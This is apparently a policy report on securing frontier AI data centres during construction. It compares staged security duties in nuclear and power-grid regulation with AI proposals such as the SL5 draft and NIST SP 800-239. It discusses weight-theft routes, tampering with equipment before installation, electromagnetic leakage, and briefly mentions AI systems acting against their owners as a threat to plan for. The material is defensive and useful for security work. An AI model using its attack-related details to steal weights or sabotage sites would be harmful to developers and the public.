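Nobody may use a SCIF until an official has accredited it. Nuclear regulators apply the same idea several times in one project, requiring more protection at each step towards a working reactor. The rule for North American electricity companies is simpler. A planned new control system must meet the security standards on the day it goes into service. In both industries, the next set of controls starts with an event that people can see and date. AI developers could copy this, although their most important event, the arrival of valuable model weights, is much harder to see than a delivery of nuclear fuel.

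### Rising duties at a nuclear plant

The main international guidance is *Security during the Lifetime of a Nuclear Facility*, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 2019. It divides a plant's life into eight stages, from planning to decommissioning, and lists the duties of the government, the regulator and the operator at each stage. Governments do not have to follow it, but its recommendations represent an international consensus. The table gives the main duties in the four stages that correspond to building an AI campus.

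| Stage | Operator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Siting | Assess local threats, the terrain and how soon armed help could arrive; start protecting sensitive information | Require operators to consider security when choosing a site |
| Design | Lay out the security areas, alarm station and guard posts | Assess the final design before licensing; ensure that people who see sensitive information pass trustworthiness checks |
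| Construction | Prevent tampering; buy security equipment from trusted sources; inspect the finished plant for prohibited items | Approve the security measures before work starts, where national rules require it |
| Commissioning | Test equipment, staff and procedures; protect nuclear material by temporary means if it arrives early | Inspect and approve the security measures before operation |

At the siting stage, the IAEA also recommends checking that the site has room for more security in case the plant needs it later. An AI developer with thousands of acres could cheaply set aside this space, as long as it isn't later used for another data hall.

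The main concern during construction is tampering, as on an AI site, and the final inspection is only one precaution against it. The operator should also check that design changes do not weaken security and, if necessary, keep security equipment in secure storage until it is installed. This is a better plan than the Americans had in Moscow, where they relied on finding the devices afterwards.

Testing covers people as well as equipment. A functional test shows whether a camera works, an operational test shows whether the guards use it correctly, and a performance test shows whether the whole system does what its designers intended. An AI company that accepted a data hall after only functional tests might have working cameras but no guards who knew how to respond to what they showed.

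The IAEA says little about contractors, naming them only in connection with plants that have stopped operating, when new firms may arrive to help. During construction, the operator has the security duties no matter who does the work, and must meet national requirements on trustworthiness. This makes responsibility clear but gives little practical help to an owner with 90 subcontractors.

Before a nuclear plant starts operating, its operator submits a security plan to the regulator. Once the regulator approves it, the plan should become part of the operating licence, so an operator that ignores it could lose the licence. An AI company's security plan has no such legal force unless the company writes it into its contracts.

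### First concrete and first fuel in the United States

US rules concentrate on two events. The first is when construction starts on parts of the plant that matter for safety or security, which can be as early as pouring their concrete foundations. From then on, the builder must have a fitness-for-duty programme, mainly drug and alcohol testing, according to *§ 26.3 Scope* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

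The fitness-for-duty programme a person follows depends on their job. People who supervise the building of sensitive parts, quality inspectors, required security guards and those who decide who may enter face strict rules, similar to those at a working plant. The workers who build the sensitive parts can follow a lighter programme (eCFR's *§ 26.4 FFD program applicability to categories of individuals*). Someone who only paves the car park is in neither group. On an AI site, this zoning by task would also cover the people who program the control systems.

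Under the lighter programme, workers take a test before they start, after certain accidents and whenever their behaviour raises suspicion. The employer can add random tests or use trained monitors to watch for signs of drug use or impairment. It must consider how many monitors each group of workers needs, but the rules set no fixed ratio. The employer must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, within 24 hours of discovering any intentional act that casts doubt on the programme's integrity.

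This would do little to find a spy. eCFR's *FFD Program for Construction* requires workers to be trustworthy and reliable "as demonstrated by the avoidance of substance abuse", and a sober spy could easily pass. The tests may still help a little, because someone with a serious drug problem can be easier to bribe or blackmail.

The second event is the arrival of fuel. eCFR's *§ 73.55 Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities* requires the plant to have its full physical protection programme in force before it allows fuel into the protected area. By then, for example, guards must search people and vehicles at the entrances, and anyone going to vital equipment must pass at least two physical barriers. The plant must lock and alarm vital areas when they are empty. It also needs an insider threat programme to monitor whether people with unescorted access remain trustworthy.

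The checks that decide who gets unescorted access have the same deadline. The plant may accept checks that a contractor did, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule, *§ 73.56 Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*. This saves work when the same specialists move between plants, but the plant then depends on how carefully the contractor did them.

Years can pass between first concrete and first fuel. During that time, other federal rules cover the quality of the work and the handling of sensitive documents, but the full programme against insiders is not yet required. An AI developer that copied only these two dates would leave most of the fit-out without the protection it needs.

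### Should the trigger be delivery or use?

The NRC may soon change the second date for fitness-for-duty programmes. Its June proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would require the full programme just before workers first load fuel into the reactor, instead of when the fuel arrives. As of 1 September, the final rule was due on 12 January 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

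The NRC argues in its proposal that unused fuel is no more dangerous in storage at the plant than it was on the way there, and that the same protection rules apply in both places. The risk starts to rise when workers load the fuel into the reactor. The NRC had already accepted this reasoning in December 2021, when it granted an exemption to Vogtle, a plant in Georgia. However, the proposal also carries out a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry, so it reflects a wish to cut costs as well as experience at Vogtle.

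The same argument would support waiting until a model arrives before applying the strictest controls against weight theft. It doesn't apply to tampering with AI chips, because someone could tamper with a server while it is still in its crate. A developer should therefore have controls against tampering in place before the equipment arrives.

The proposal would also let plants escort construction workers instead of putting them through the drug-testing programme. The NRC defines an escort as someone who directly observes the worker, and would require escorts to follow the stricter programme. The change is mainly for people who are on site briefly. Vogtle also received an exemption for this in June 2019.

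An AI campus could make the same distinction. If a specialist comes for two days to start up a cooling machine, an escort is probably cheaper and faster than a thorough background check. An electrician who will spend ten months in sensitive rooms would otherwise need an escort the whole time, so vetting makes more sense.

Some people will try to cheat on checks that have consequences. Every year, about 25 to 30 percent of the violations in the nuclear industry's drug and alcohol testing programmes are attempts to defeat the test, often by submitting a substitute sample. Contractors' and suppliers' workers test positive two to three times as often as plants' own employees. An AI company that relies on forms its contractors fill in should expect some false answers and check at least some of the forms.

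### Hold points in Britain

British guidance deals with the building phase more directly. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Civil Nuclear Construction Sites* (2025), written for its inspectors, identifies two main risks before nuclear material arrives. One is that people or equipment on the building site could threaten a nuclear site next door. The other is that someone could introduce a defect that makes the new plant unsafe or insecure once it is running. Insiders could be involved in either.

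ONR expects the developer to divide the project into phases and to increase security as the risk rises. A phase might begin with ground investigations, the first nuclear concrete, the main mechanical and electrical installation, the arrival of nuclear material or the first nuclear chain reaction. Between phases there should be "hold points", which give the regulator time to assess the new security plan and the developer time to show that the new measures work reliably before the risk increases.

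Inspectors should also ask whether the plan identifies the stage of construction at which a hidden defect starts to matter. This is probably the most useful question for an AI developer to copy. In a data hall, that stage comes well before the racks arrive, perhaps when electricians start installing power controls.

ONR recommends searching the empty spaces in a structure and then securing them. Inspectors could do the same above the ceilings and under the floors of an AI campus's network rooms. They would need to finish the search before crews covered these spaces, so the construction schedule has to include it.

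The guidance for contractors is also more detailed than the international guide's. Each main contractor should have a security management plan, which the developer's security manager approves and the developer audits. Main contractors follow the same security arrangements as the developer's own staff, unless the developer documents an exception. The developer remains responsible for work that a contractor has agreed to do.

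These sites have many short-term workers, so ONR recommends matching the level of vetting to each person's access and role, with separate zones for people who have passed stricter checks. Electronic security also has to suit an unfinished site. For example, cameras and sensors can run on batteries, generators or solar panels where there is no mains electricity, so a delay in permanent power needn't leave a site without cameras.

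Nuclear sites with several reactors face the same overlap as Abilene when one reactor is running and another is still under construction. ONR calls this the most complex period for security. Construction that needs tower cranes should finish before an adjacent reactor starts, and no crane should reach over a working reactor's perimeter in a way that weakens its security. Few AI developers would delay opening a finished hall because of a crane, but they could at least plan where the cranes stand.

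The regulator can enforce much of this. *The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* require an approved security plan for every nuclear premises, and ONR must approve the plan before it grants a site licence. However, the legal category of "nuclear construction site" covers only sites within 5 kilometres of an existing nuclear site, although a hidden defect could be just as dangerous at a more isolated plant.

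ONR's published guidance is general and does not describe security at Hinkley Point C, the nuclear plant under construction in Somerset, but a fire safety case there gives some idea of how the regulator works on a building site. NEI Magazine's *Hinkley faces fire safety action* reports that ONR served an enforcement notice on five organisations after inspecting an unfinished electrical building in December 2025. Inspectors had found too few emergency exits for the number of workers, combustible material in a staircase and no adequate fire risk assessment. The notice did not concern sabotage, but it shows that a regulator can enter an unfinished building and hold several firms responsible for it at once.

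### How do power grids decide when a new asset must comply?

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. Its Critical Infrastructure Protection standards (NERC CIP) classify control systems as high, medium or low impact, based on how much their loss or misuse could harm the grid. Most of the detailed requirements apply to the high and medium groups.

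A new system that a utility plans, such as the controls for a modernised substation, must comply when it is commissioned. If a change the utility did not plan moves a system into a higher impact category, the utility generally gets 12 months to comply, or 24 months if it has never had a high- or medium-impact system before.

The same distinction would help an AI company moving a frontier model into a hall built for ordinary cloud computing. The move is planned, so the stricter controls should be ready on the day it happens. A grace period makes sense only when the owner could not have foreseen the change.

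The disadvantage of using the commissioning date is that it leaves earlier work largely to the utility's judgement. For example, the utility has to confirm people's identity and check up to seven years of criminal records before giving them unescorted access to the more important systems. A contractor who wired the same equipment before commissioning might never have had these checks.

The supplier rules start earlier, at the purchasing stage. NERC's standard CIP-013 requires utilities to have a plan for security risks when they buy high- and medium-impact systems. The plan has to cover how suppliers report security incidents and known weaknesses, how the utility checks that software is genuine, and how it controls suppliers' remote access. Suppliers should also tell the utility when one of their employees no longer needs access.

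CIP-013 places these duties on utilities, since NERC does not regulate their suppliers. The standard does not require utilities to renegotiate existing contracts, and auditors do not judge a contract's terms or whether the supplier kept to them. A utility could therefore comply and still have a supplier that refuses to report its weaknesses. An AI developer has more freedom to do better because it can make these terms a condition of a very large order.

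### Matching events on an AI site

Several events at an AI site change what an attacker could do there, although no AI site has an exact equivalent of nuclear fuel or a substation. The table matches these events with the closest ones in the nuclear and grid rules. The choice of controls is inferred from those rules and from the order of work on AI sites.

| Event on the AI site | Nearest equivalent | What should already be working |
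|---|---|---|
| Order for sensitive equipment | Purchase of a grid control system | Supplier checks and security terms in the contract |
| Start of work on sensitive rooms or controls | The point at which a hidden defect could matter | Zones, vetted crews, and inspection before walls close |
| First accelerator delivered | Fuel arrives at the plant | Guarded storage, locks, cameras and a record of everyone who enters |
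| First network connection | Grid control system commissioned | Builders' accounts closed, remote access controlled, monitoring staffed |
| First weights loaded | Fuel loaded into the reactor | Full checks on people with unescorted access, and independent approval |

Each event needs an exact definition. "First accelerator delivered" should mean the first delivery to any place the project uses, including a warehouse, because tampering could happen there. "First network connection" is also ambiguous, because a site may connect its cooling controls to a supplier months before it connects its servers to the outside world. Each of these connections should have its own approval.

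The weights are the hardest to define. Nuclear fuel arrives finished, in an expected shipment. An AI model trained on site starts as random numbers, which are worth nothing to a thief, and becomes more valuable as training goes on. The hazard therefore grows inside the building instead of arriving in a delivery.

The company might also copy in an existing model over the network. Guards at the entrance would not see this, and an engineer might consider it a brief test. Connecting the network is therefore the last step that people in the building can easily control. It would be sensible to complete most of the checks by then, and to keep protected models and training code out of the hall until a named person has approved it.

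Test runs also need a rule. OpenAI's early work at Abilene included inference, which requires a trained model, so some weights were already in the building. OpenAI did not say how valuable they were. A developer could allow only public or low-value models at first and keep its best ones out until the final approval, so that engineers could find faults in the hall without putting those models at risk.

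### What is different about AI?

The first difference is the time available. Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene in June 2025, and OpenAI announced on 22 July that it was using them. The last three events in the table therefore happened within about seven weeks. Two-week pauses before the network connection and again before the first weights would have taken more than half of that time.

Pauses like these would be expensive, but perhaps not unreasonably so. Bentley remarked that a day's delay could cost millions. Assuming $3 million a day, a four-week pause would cost $84 million, or about 0.6 percent of the $15 billion joint venture that owns the buildings. A developer could avoid much of the cost by testing the locks and logs while electricians were still finishing the hall. Later halls with the same design might need shorter pauses, because inspectors would know what to look for.

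Nuclear projects have more time to adjust than AI data centres do. The two exemptions at Vogtle were 30 months apart, and the plant was still under construction when it received the second. Abilene went from bare land to its first training jobs in less than 14 months. An AI developer needs to agree all the events and controls before construction starts, because it would be too late to write the rules for the first delivery once it arrives.

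AI sites also lack a security regulator with the power to stop work. Britain's NPSA recommends security reviews at the end of construction and a year later. These reviews have clear dates, like the nuclear hold points, but the NPSA only advises, so a developer that fails a review can still open the building.

A contract could replace some of the regulator's power by letting the AI company refuse to load its models, or withhold part of the payment, until an independent inspector had approved the hall. This would work best if the company had somewhere else to run its models in the meantime. Otherwise, the other parties to the negotiation would know that the company was under pressure to accept the hall as it was.

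There will probably be exceptions, as there were at Vogtle. The NRC published its exemptions, so outsiders could examine and dispute its reasoning. An AI company could waive its own rule privately, just before a training run. Careless waivers would be harder to grant if the contract required a written reason, an end date, and the signature of someone whose bonus did not depend on the opening date.

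## What has been proposed for AI sites, and does it cover the building phase?

Several groups have proposed security standards or programmes for AI data centres, but these mostly concern equipment and finished buildings, and cover very little about builders or handover. AI developers have no equivalent of the construction security plan that SCIF builders follow, or of the regulator that British nuclear builders have to satisfy before moving from one phase to the next.

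Thiergart and colleagues wrote the most detailed proposal, the SL5 Task Force's draft standard of March 2026. Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST followed in July. Nevo's 2025 essay proposes a US government programme to make SL5 possible. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, draws on input from 21 experts and makes four policy recommendations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of an AI training site.

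The table compares their recommendations. "None" means that the proposal makes no recommendation on that subject.

| Proposal | Builders | Equipment | Site | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues | Security terms for subcontractors, but no vetting of building trades | Supplier checks, inspections and sample tests | Sensitive areas built to part of ICD 705 | Approval by the company's own security officer |
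| Guo and Tomlinson | Left to a separate initiative | Protection for firmware; supply chain left to the separate initiative | Left to the separate initiative | Early testing and compliance checks, without details for buildings |
| Nevo | Better screening, but for AI staff | A map of suppliers, shipping routes and handling | A study of construction requirements, then prototypes | None |
| IAPS | None | Moving key supply chains out of China | A new standard, developed in phases | None |
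| Foundation for American Innovation | None | Vetting of firmware suppliers | Names physical security as a gap | None |

The security industry already knows that construction is a problem. The Security Industry Association (2025), a trade group, warns of the risk of running live halls next to building work. It also warns that rapid growth has attracted architects, contractors and installers who do good work elsewhere but may not know how data centres normally operate. These newcomers would probably benefit most from a written standard, because they have no experience of earlier data centre projects to rely on.

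### What would the SL5 draft require?

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit founded in March 2025. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. About 100 people work on the technical side, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre providers. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head for their contributions, but note that those thanked do not necessarily endorse the whole draft.

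Crews at Abilene took about ten months to finish one data hall, so a company that wanted to reach SL5 within six months would already need a suitable building. Draft version 0.1 therefore focuses on measures that take years to arrange, such as facilities and hardware. It adds these to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and leaves most other controls to later versions.

The attacker in the draft has a budget of up to $1 billion, years to work, and access built up over decades. Such an attacker could start before a site has working locks. Thiergart and colleagues list insiders, suppliers and physical intrusion among the threats but do not discuss the construction period separately.

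Their design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. Within it, the systems that use model weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single facility. Hardware limits how quickly data can leave an enclave, so copying out a whole model would take too long to be practical. At a limit of 1 megabit per second, a 2-terabyte model would take about six months to copy. Both numbers are illustrative, since the draft leaves the limit open. The protection works only if every data cable leaving the enclave passes through the limiter, so somebody needs to check and record the cabling during fit-out.

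All of this equipment has to be in Red Zones, which need an unbroken barrier of walls, floor and ceiling. Red Zones have no windows unless a safety code requires them, and every entrance has a vestibule with two sets of interlocking doors. The racks that process protected models also need shielding that weakens electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Thiergart and colleagues want builders to include protection against emissions during construction as far as practicable. The crews who fit wall panels and seal the gaps around pipes would therefore be doing security work.

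Alarms must bring a response within five minutes if protected material is accessible in the room, or within 15 minutes if staff have locked it in approved containers. A hall full of running servers would probably fall under the five-minute rule. A rural campus would need its own response force to meet that limit, and the owner would have to include the force and a place to station it in the plans.

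The draft uses only part of ICD 705, and which part depends on what the company wants to prevent. One company might worry mainly about theft of weights and encryption keys, while another might also plan for sabotage, theft of research ideas, or AI systems that act against their owners. During construction, a company that planned only for theft might do little to protect its power and cooling plant. Thiergart and colleagues list the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire suppression between Red Zones as an open question.

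The equipment requirements also need an early start, because AI companies would have to tell chip makers which security features they want before the designs are finished. Today's chips fall short of the draft's requirements. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the type installed at Abilene, depend on the server's main processor for some of their protections. Thiergart and colleagues also point out that commercial chip makers do not design these protections to withstand physical attacks. Buyers therefore should not expect the chip's own defences to make up for careless storage or installation.

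### Does the draft include a construction security plan?

The proposal by Thiergart and colleagues does not cover the building phase. They cite the technical specifications that require a construction security plan for SCIFs but do not adopt the plan by name, though a company could include it in its chosen part of ICD 705. Their description of ICD 705 mentions walls, alarms, access control, soundproofing and protection against emissions, but not the plan, the observers who watch uncleared workers, or secure storage for building materials.

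Part of the reason for this gap may be that the proposals are based on SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls for information systems and the organisations that run them. Its rule on unescorted access, for instance, applies to "the facility where the system resides", and for most of the construction period no system resides there. Adding AI requirements to the catalogue will not fill the gap unless someone also writes controls for the period before the system is installed.

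At least one person working on SL5 has considered the problem. An unsigned web prototype, *SL5 Control Catalog*, lists "Distrust Construction Firms" as an optional assumption, next to two unfilled placeholders. The prototype may not belong to the Task Force, so it does not show that the Task Force plans to add such controls.

The draft also changes who approves the finished site. On a SCIF project, the site security manager writes the plan and an independent official accredits the result. The draft lets the company's chief security officer or site security manager be the accreditation authority, so an employee of the company waiting to use the hall could both write the security plan and decide whether the site had met it.

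One practical argument for self-certification is that a private company cannot simply ask the government to accredit a commercial data hall. The company also has a strong interest in protecting its own models. But it may have an even stronger interest in opening on time, and outsiders could not tell a careful approval from a hurried one. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation, and leave the question open. Barring the site security manager from approving their own work would be a simple improvement, and using an outside inspector would be better still.

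Thiergart's team is also prototyping mock SL5 data centres with leading AI companies, according to MATS, a research training programme. These could be a good place to test rules for builders. A full-size mock hall would need electricians and pipefitters too, so the team could measure how much escorts and inspections slow them down, a figure nobody has published for an AI site.

### What does NIST's draft leave out?

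Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, is a joint project of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It starts from NIST's existing guidance for high-performance computing, the large systems that scientists use for simulations, and then works out how AI data centres differ. The result covers the computing environment, which it divides into four zones:

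- The computing zone trains and runs models.
- The data storage zone holds training data and other files.
- The access zone handles users and outside connections.
- The management zone configures and monitors the rest.

These are parts of a computer system, so a security manager could not use them to decide where to put fences or which electricians to escort.

In their draft, Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, operational technology, the supply chain and personnel to what they call a "correlative initiative". Those subjects include almost everything that needs protecting before the servers are switched on. They do warn that contractors could abuse their access and that attacks on power or cooling could stop the computers.

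The choice is understandable, because the supercomputing community already uses the guidance that NIST built on. But it means NIST started with the servers, which arrive last. A developer who began construction in August 2026 could read NIST's advice on protecting equipment that might not be delivered for a year, but would still be waiting for its advice on the building.

Guo and Tomlinson's call for "verification-by-design" could still help with construction. They recommend testing, monitoring and compliance checks from the earliest stages of a data centre's development. An owner could apply this by having inspectors record what is behind a wall before crews close it. But the draft gives no instructions for doing so, and the benefits it describes come from continuous monitoring, which is more useful for computers than for the building's structure.

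NIST has started to discuss construction. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), the page for an online workshop on 22 and 23 July, listed facility construction among the topics. On the first day, one of four discussion groups had 75 minutes to cover construction, operational technology, power, sustainability, and physical and personnel security, according to the agenda from NIST (2026).

The second day included a session of four talks on operational technology, construction and physical security. Luis Cosio of the SL5 team gave what was probably the most relevant talk, on "AI705", an adaptation of ICD 705 for AI data centres. AI705 would be a natural place for a construction security plan, but the talk's title refers only to secure work areas and protection against emissions. The other talks covered gaps between older practice and AI infrastructure, defence across computers and building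 plant, and the use of AI to manage a data centre.

The first day also included a talk by Jair Aguirre called "RAND SL3 Standard". A standard for SL3 could be more useful to builders than one for SL5, because more companies could afford to meet it and SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. The title does not show whether RAND's standard covers construction.

NIST published SP 800-239 four days after the workshop and accepted comments until 25 September. Guo and Tomlinson describe a framework for the whole data centre as an "ongoing effort" and give no date for it. Tomlinson, who works at CAISI, gave a separate talk at the workshop on a framework for AI data centre security standards. Until the wider framework appears, a short interim guide to the construction period is probably the most useful thing a developer could ask NIST for, since campuses are already being built.

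### What did the other proposals add?

RAND's 2024 report gave the field most of its vocabulary. It described 38 ways to attack a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Several entries in RAND's list, which Nevo reproduces, could involve builders or suppliers, such as compromised equipment, vendors with access to information, and placing a candidate in a job. But the list doesn't include construction as a separate opportunity for attack.

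Nevo goes further, proposing that CAISI, the Defense Department and the Energy Department conduct a feasibility study for an SL5 data centre, including "detailed construction requirements". The government would then build small prototypes that run models but do not train them. If these worked, it would lead the construction of full-scale sites at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites and operate them with private partners, much as it runs the Energy Department's national laboratories.

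Government ownership would make it easier to use cleared workers and official inspectors, two of the hardest things for a private developer to arrange. But Nevo would limit physical access to vetted people needed for the facility's "operation", and does not explain what checks the builders would face. The feasibility study would have to settle this before anyone hired a contractor.

Nevo also wants the Commerce Department to map AI supply chains from manufacture to deployment, including shipping routes and handling, to find where tampering could happen. A buyer could use the map to decide which deliveries need a courier or guarded storage. The map would also help an attacker, so the government would need to restrict access to the details.

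RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a narrower kind of SL5 site, which would run finished models for uses such as national security and emergency response. The design strictly separates its systems and uses data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. RAND says such a site "can be implemented today using proven technologies", but accepts that fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for many uses. Companies that train new models could not easily work this way. Even a very secure design depends on builders installing what it specifies, so the site would still need close inspection during construction.

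IAPS's definition of the problem comes closest to including construction. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich define AI data centre security as security affected by decisions made while planning, building and operating the sites. They also warn that cables, cooling or power systems could be tampered with before installation. Their main recommendation is a standard that starts from current best practice and later becomes strong enough to stop the most capable states.

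This phased approach would let companies start soon, but current practice is a poor baseline for construction because traditional building contracts require little security. The first phase would need to take its rules for builders from SCIFs or nuclear sites instead. IAPS also wants governments to move the supply of key components from China to more trusted places. Harris and Harris expect this to take years, so it would not help a campus that is ordering equipment now.

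The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed general standards such as SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security. It found that they were not designed for AI training, and recommended adding AI-specific requirements to them instead of starting again. Thiergart and colleagues took this approach in their draft a month later.

The foundation's analysis assumes a data centre with one owner and one tenant. This simplification is reasonable, but it leaves out much of what makes construction hard to secure. On a campus with as many parties as Abilene, a requirement that begins "the organisation must" does not specify which party is responsible. A standard for AI sites therefore needs to assign each duty to the developer, the cloud provider or the AI company, or at least require them to divide the duties by contract.

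### Does any law apply before a site opens?

No US law specific to AI appears to require developers to protect a data centre from insiders or tampering during construction. Other laws, such as those on employment and safety, already apply to construction sites, and federal restrictions can affect which foreign equipment a developer buys.

Federal policy has put more effort into speeding up construction than into securing it. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared data centre construction a national security imperative, according to American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). NIST held its workshop because the plan called for technical standards. Construction has continued while NIST works on the standards, so the policy may lead to many data centres being built before any standard covers them. The American Security Project recommends a cross-government coordinating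 body to improve threat assessment and emergency management.

Witnesses gave Congress similar advice on 29 April 2026, telling a House Homeland Security subcommittee that the government should do more to recognise what an attack on a data centre could do, and to prevent one. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, said that the resilience of data centres deserved as much attention as the debate over building them. Bloomberg Government's account of the hearing focuses on attacks against operating data centres. It also reports that the Trump administration had given no sign of wanting new security requirements for the sector. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had planned to study how data centre failures could spread to services such as healthcare, but that work stopped during a partial government shutdown.

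State AI laws regulate the companies that develop models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer could choose to describe construction security in its framework, but its duties under these laws don't depend on whether it is building data centres. Neither law appears to regulate the contractors who build them.

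Breach-reporting laws are also poorly suited to the building phase. More than 50 state laws require companies to disclose some breaches, and federal agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission have their own rules. The state laws mainly protect personal data, which an unfinished data hall is unlikely to hold. If an electrician found a strange device inside a cooling controller, the owner might not have to tell anyone outside the project.

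IAPS wants AI companies and governments to share information about both incidents and near misses. It cites a 2023 breach that OpenAI did not report to the authorities because the company judged that the attacker was acting alone. The United States could include AI data centres in a forthcoming federal rule on reporting cyber incidents. To help with construction, that rule would need to cover tampering found before a site opens. Other developers could then check whether they had bought the same controller or hired the same installer.

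### Who could impose security duties?

Developers have some incentive to protect their sites, but Nevo gives two reasons why they may do too little. First, a company suffers only part of the harm from an attack. If a foreign state plants a back door for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits are unaffected. Second, a company that spends heavily on security can fall behind competitors that do not. Both reasons apply strongly to construction, where tampering might go unnoticed for years and every extra inspection could delay the opening.

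NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but federal agencies can make it binding on their contractors, without a new AI law, by writing it into contracts. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the expectations in NIST's draft may become part of federal procurement requirements and wider commercial practice. Procurement requirements would apply to companies that sell to the government, though perhaps not to a campus they use only for commercial work.

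Export rules could be more effective abroad, because a frontier AI campus in the Gulf depends on US chips. IAPS suggests using export licences to discourage the use of Chinese components. The US government could also use these licences to set conditions on who vets the builders and whether independent inspectors can enter the site. It would have to set those conditions early, because the walls will already be built when the chips arrive.

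Government rules would not guarantee good security. IAPS points out that foreign states often breach even high-security government systems, and a badly written rule could make developers spend money on paperwork. A short list of duties with regular inspections would probably improve security more than a long standard with which companies certify their own compliance.

As a customer, an AI company can put a construction security plan into its lease or building contract without waiting for NIST, and it can already buy the services it needs. Salute, a company that serves data centre operators, offers guards and security technology from the first stages of construction. AI companies have less influence over equipment, because only a few firms make the most important AI hardware. Developers might also prefer a tenant that asks for less, because AI companies compete for sites. If several large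 AI companies, after taking legal advice on competition rules, required the same basic plan, developers would find the plan harder to avoid and contractors would have only one set of rules to learn.

Insurers already study fires, leaks and other accidents on data centre projects, so they have relevant experience. According to IAPS, a standard would let companies show insurers how secure they are. An insurer could then offer lower premiums to companies that met it. But insurers need evidence that a measure reduces claims. Fires have produced plenty of claims, while no case of tampering at an AI construction site has been publicly confirmed, so insurers may have trouble pricing the risk of tampering. The theft of a model might also harm national security without leading to a claim on the builder's policy.

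Lenders may have more influence during construction. Bloomberg Government reports that data centres obtained more than $178 billion in credit deals in 2025, and lenders to large projects often release the money in stages as work progresses. They could hold back the last part of a loan until an independent inspector had approved the hall. On a $10 billion loan, holding back 1 percent would give the borrower a $100 million incentive to pass. However, lenders might object to a security rule that could delay the site's opening, because they rely on its earnings for repayment. The borrower would therefore need to agree the inspection dates with its lenders before signing the loan, and leave time in the schedule to fix any problems the inspector found.

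## Can security be added later?

An AI developer can add some protections to a running campus in a day, others only by shutting down a hall, and a few not at all. People who work on AI security disagree about how much a developer should do before opening. Some want strong security designed in from the start, while others would open quickly and upgrade when the threat justifies it. A newer idea is to rely on protections inside the AI chips, so that security depends less on the building.

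### Why build it in from the start?

The SL5 Task Force and Gladstone AI both want developers to design security into data centres from the start. In the Gladstone study, Harris and Harris write that "security can't be bolted on later" and that developers probably cannot retrofit a finished data centre to meet SL5.

Some protections are hard to add later, such as those against leaks of electromagnetic signals, sound and vibration, which can reveal what a computer is doing. The standard defences include shielding, a minimum distance between air ducts and sensitive equipment, and fibre-optic cable instead of copper. An architect can easily move a duct on a drawing, but once the hall is full of servers, moving it means taking apart the ceiling above them.

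It is less clear how much shielding matters. One view is that the signals it blocks carry too little information to copy a whole model but could reveal the encryption keys that protect it. Harris and Harris think some states may be able to steal weights directly from these signals, but they redacted their reasons. The only indication they share is a demonstration in which hackers worked out the structure of a small AI model from its hardware's power use, which is far less than copying the weights of a large one.

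The argument is stronger for the chips themselves because, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, an AI company has to ask for security features before their design is finished.

Upgrades also take time. A security expert told Harris and Harris that even SL4 measures would take 18 months to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly need new buildings. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI companies to need SL5 as they approach fully automated AI research. A company that started work only then might finish long after it needed the protection.

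But Harris and Harris also describe a weakness that is easy to fix later. Former special forces personnel told them that an attack costing less than $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. Simple, cheap additions to the site could block the cheapest versions of this attack. Harris and Harris also want the government to fund trial retrofits, which would make little sense if retrofitting never worked. IAPS makes the more modest claim that early security is simpler, cheaper and "sometimes necessary". That fits the case of the US embassy in Moscow, which the Americans eventually made usable at great expense.

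### The case for building fast

A former OpenAI researcher offered Harris and Harris a guess about the commercial motive, without direct knowledge of what OpenAI's leaders thought. The researcher's guess was that the leaders know China has probably penetrated the company but do not care, because nobody will fire them for bad security. The researcher thought they would lose their power and their "chance at glory" if they spent more effort on security and fell behind in the race to build human-level AI.

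A more sympathetic case for speed comes partly from people who want better security. Thiergart said in a 2025 talk that the industry has to keep innovating at a competitive pace. Separating information as strictly as US government programmes do would reduce productivity too much, and few engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside the computers.

Another reason to wait is that nobody knows exactly what to build. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether the systems that hold model weights need their own rack, room or building, or how much shielding the racks need. A developer who followed their draft today might pay for a building that the final version does not require, or for one that does not meet its requirements.

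Waiting to add security is risky because an attacker may give no warning, as in the Brussels bugging. An AI company that waits for evidence of an attack may find it only after someone has stolen its model, and upgrading security then would protect only later models.

The SL5 Task Force's six-month target implies a middle course, in which a company pays early only for features that would take longer than that to add. The draft does not list these features for builders, but some likely ones follow from its requirements:

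- space for double-door entrances around each sensitive room
- floors strong enough for shielded racks
- walls that builders could later join into a continuous barrier
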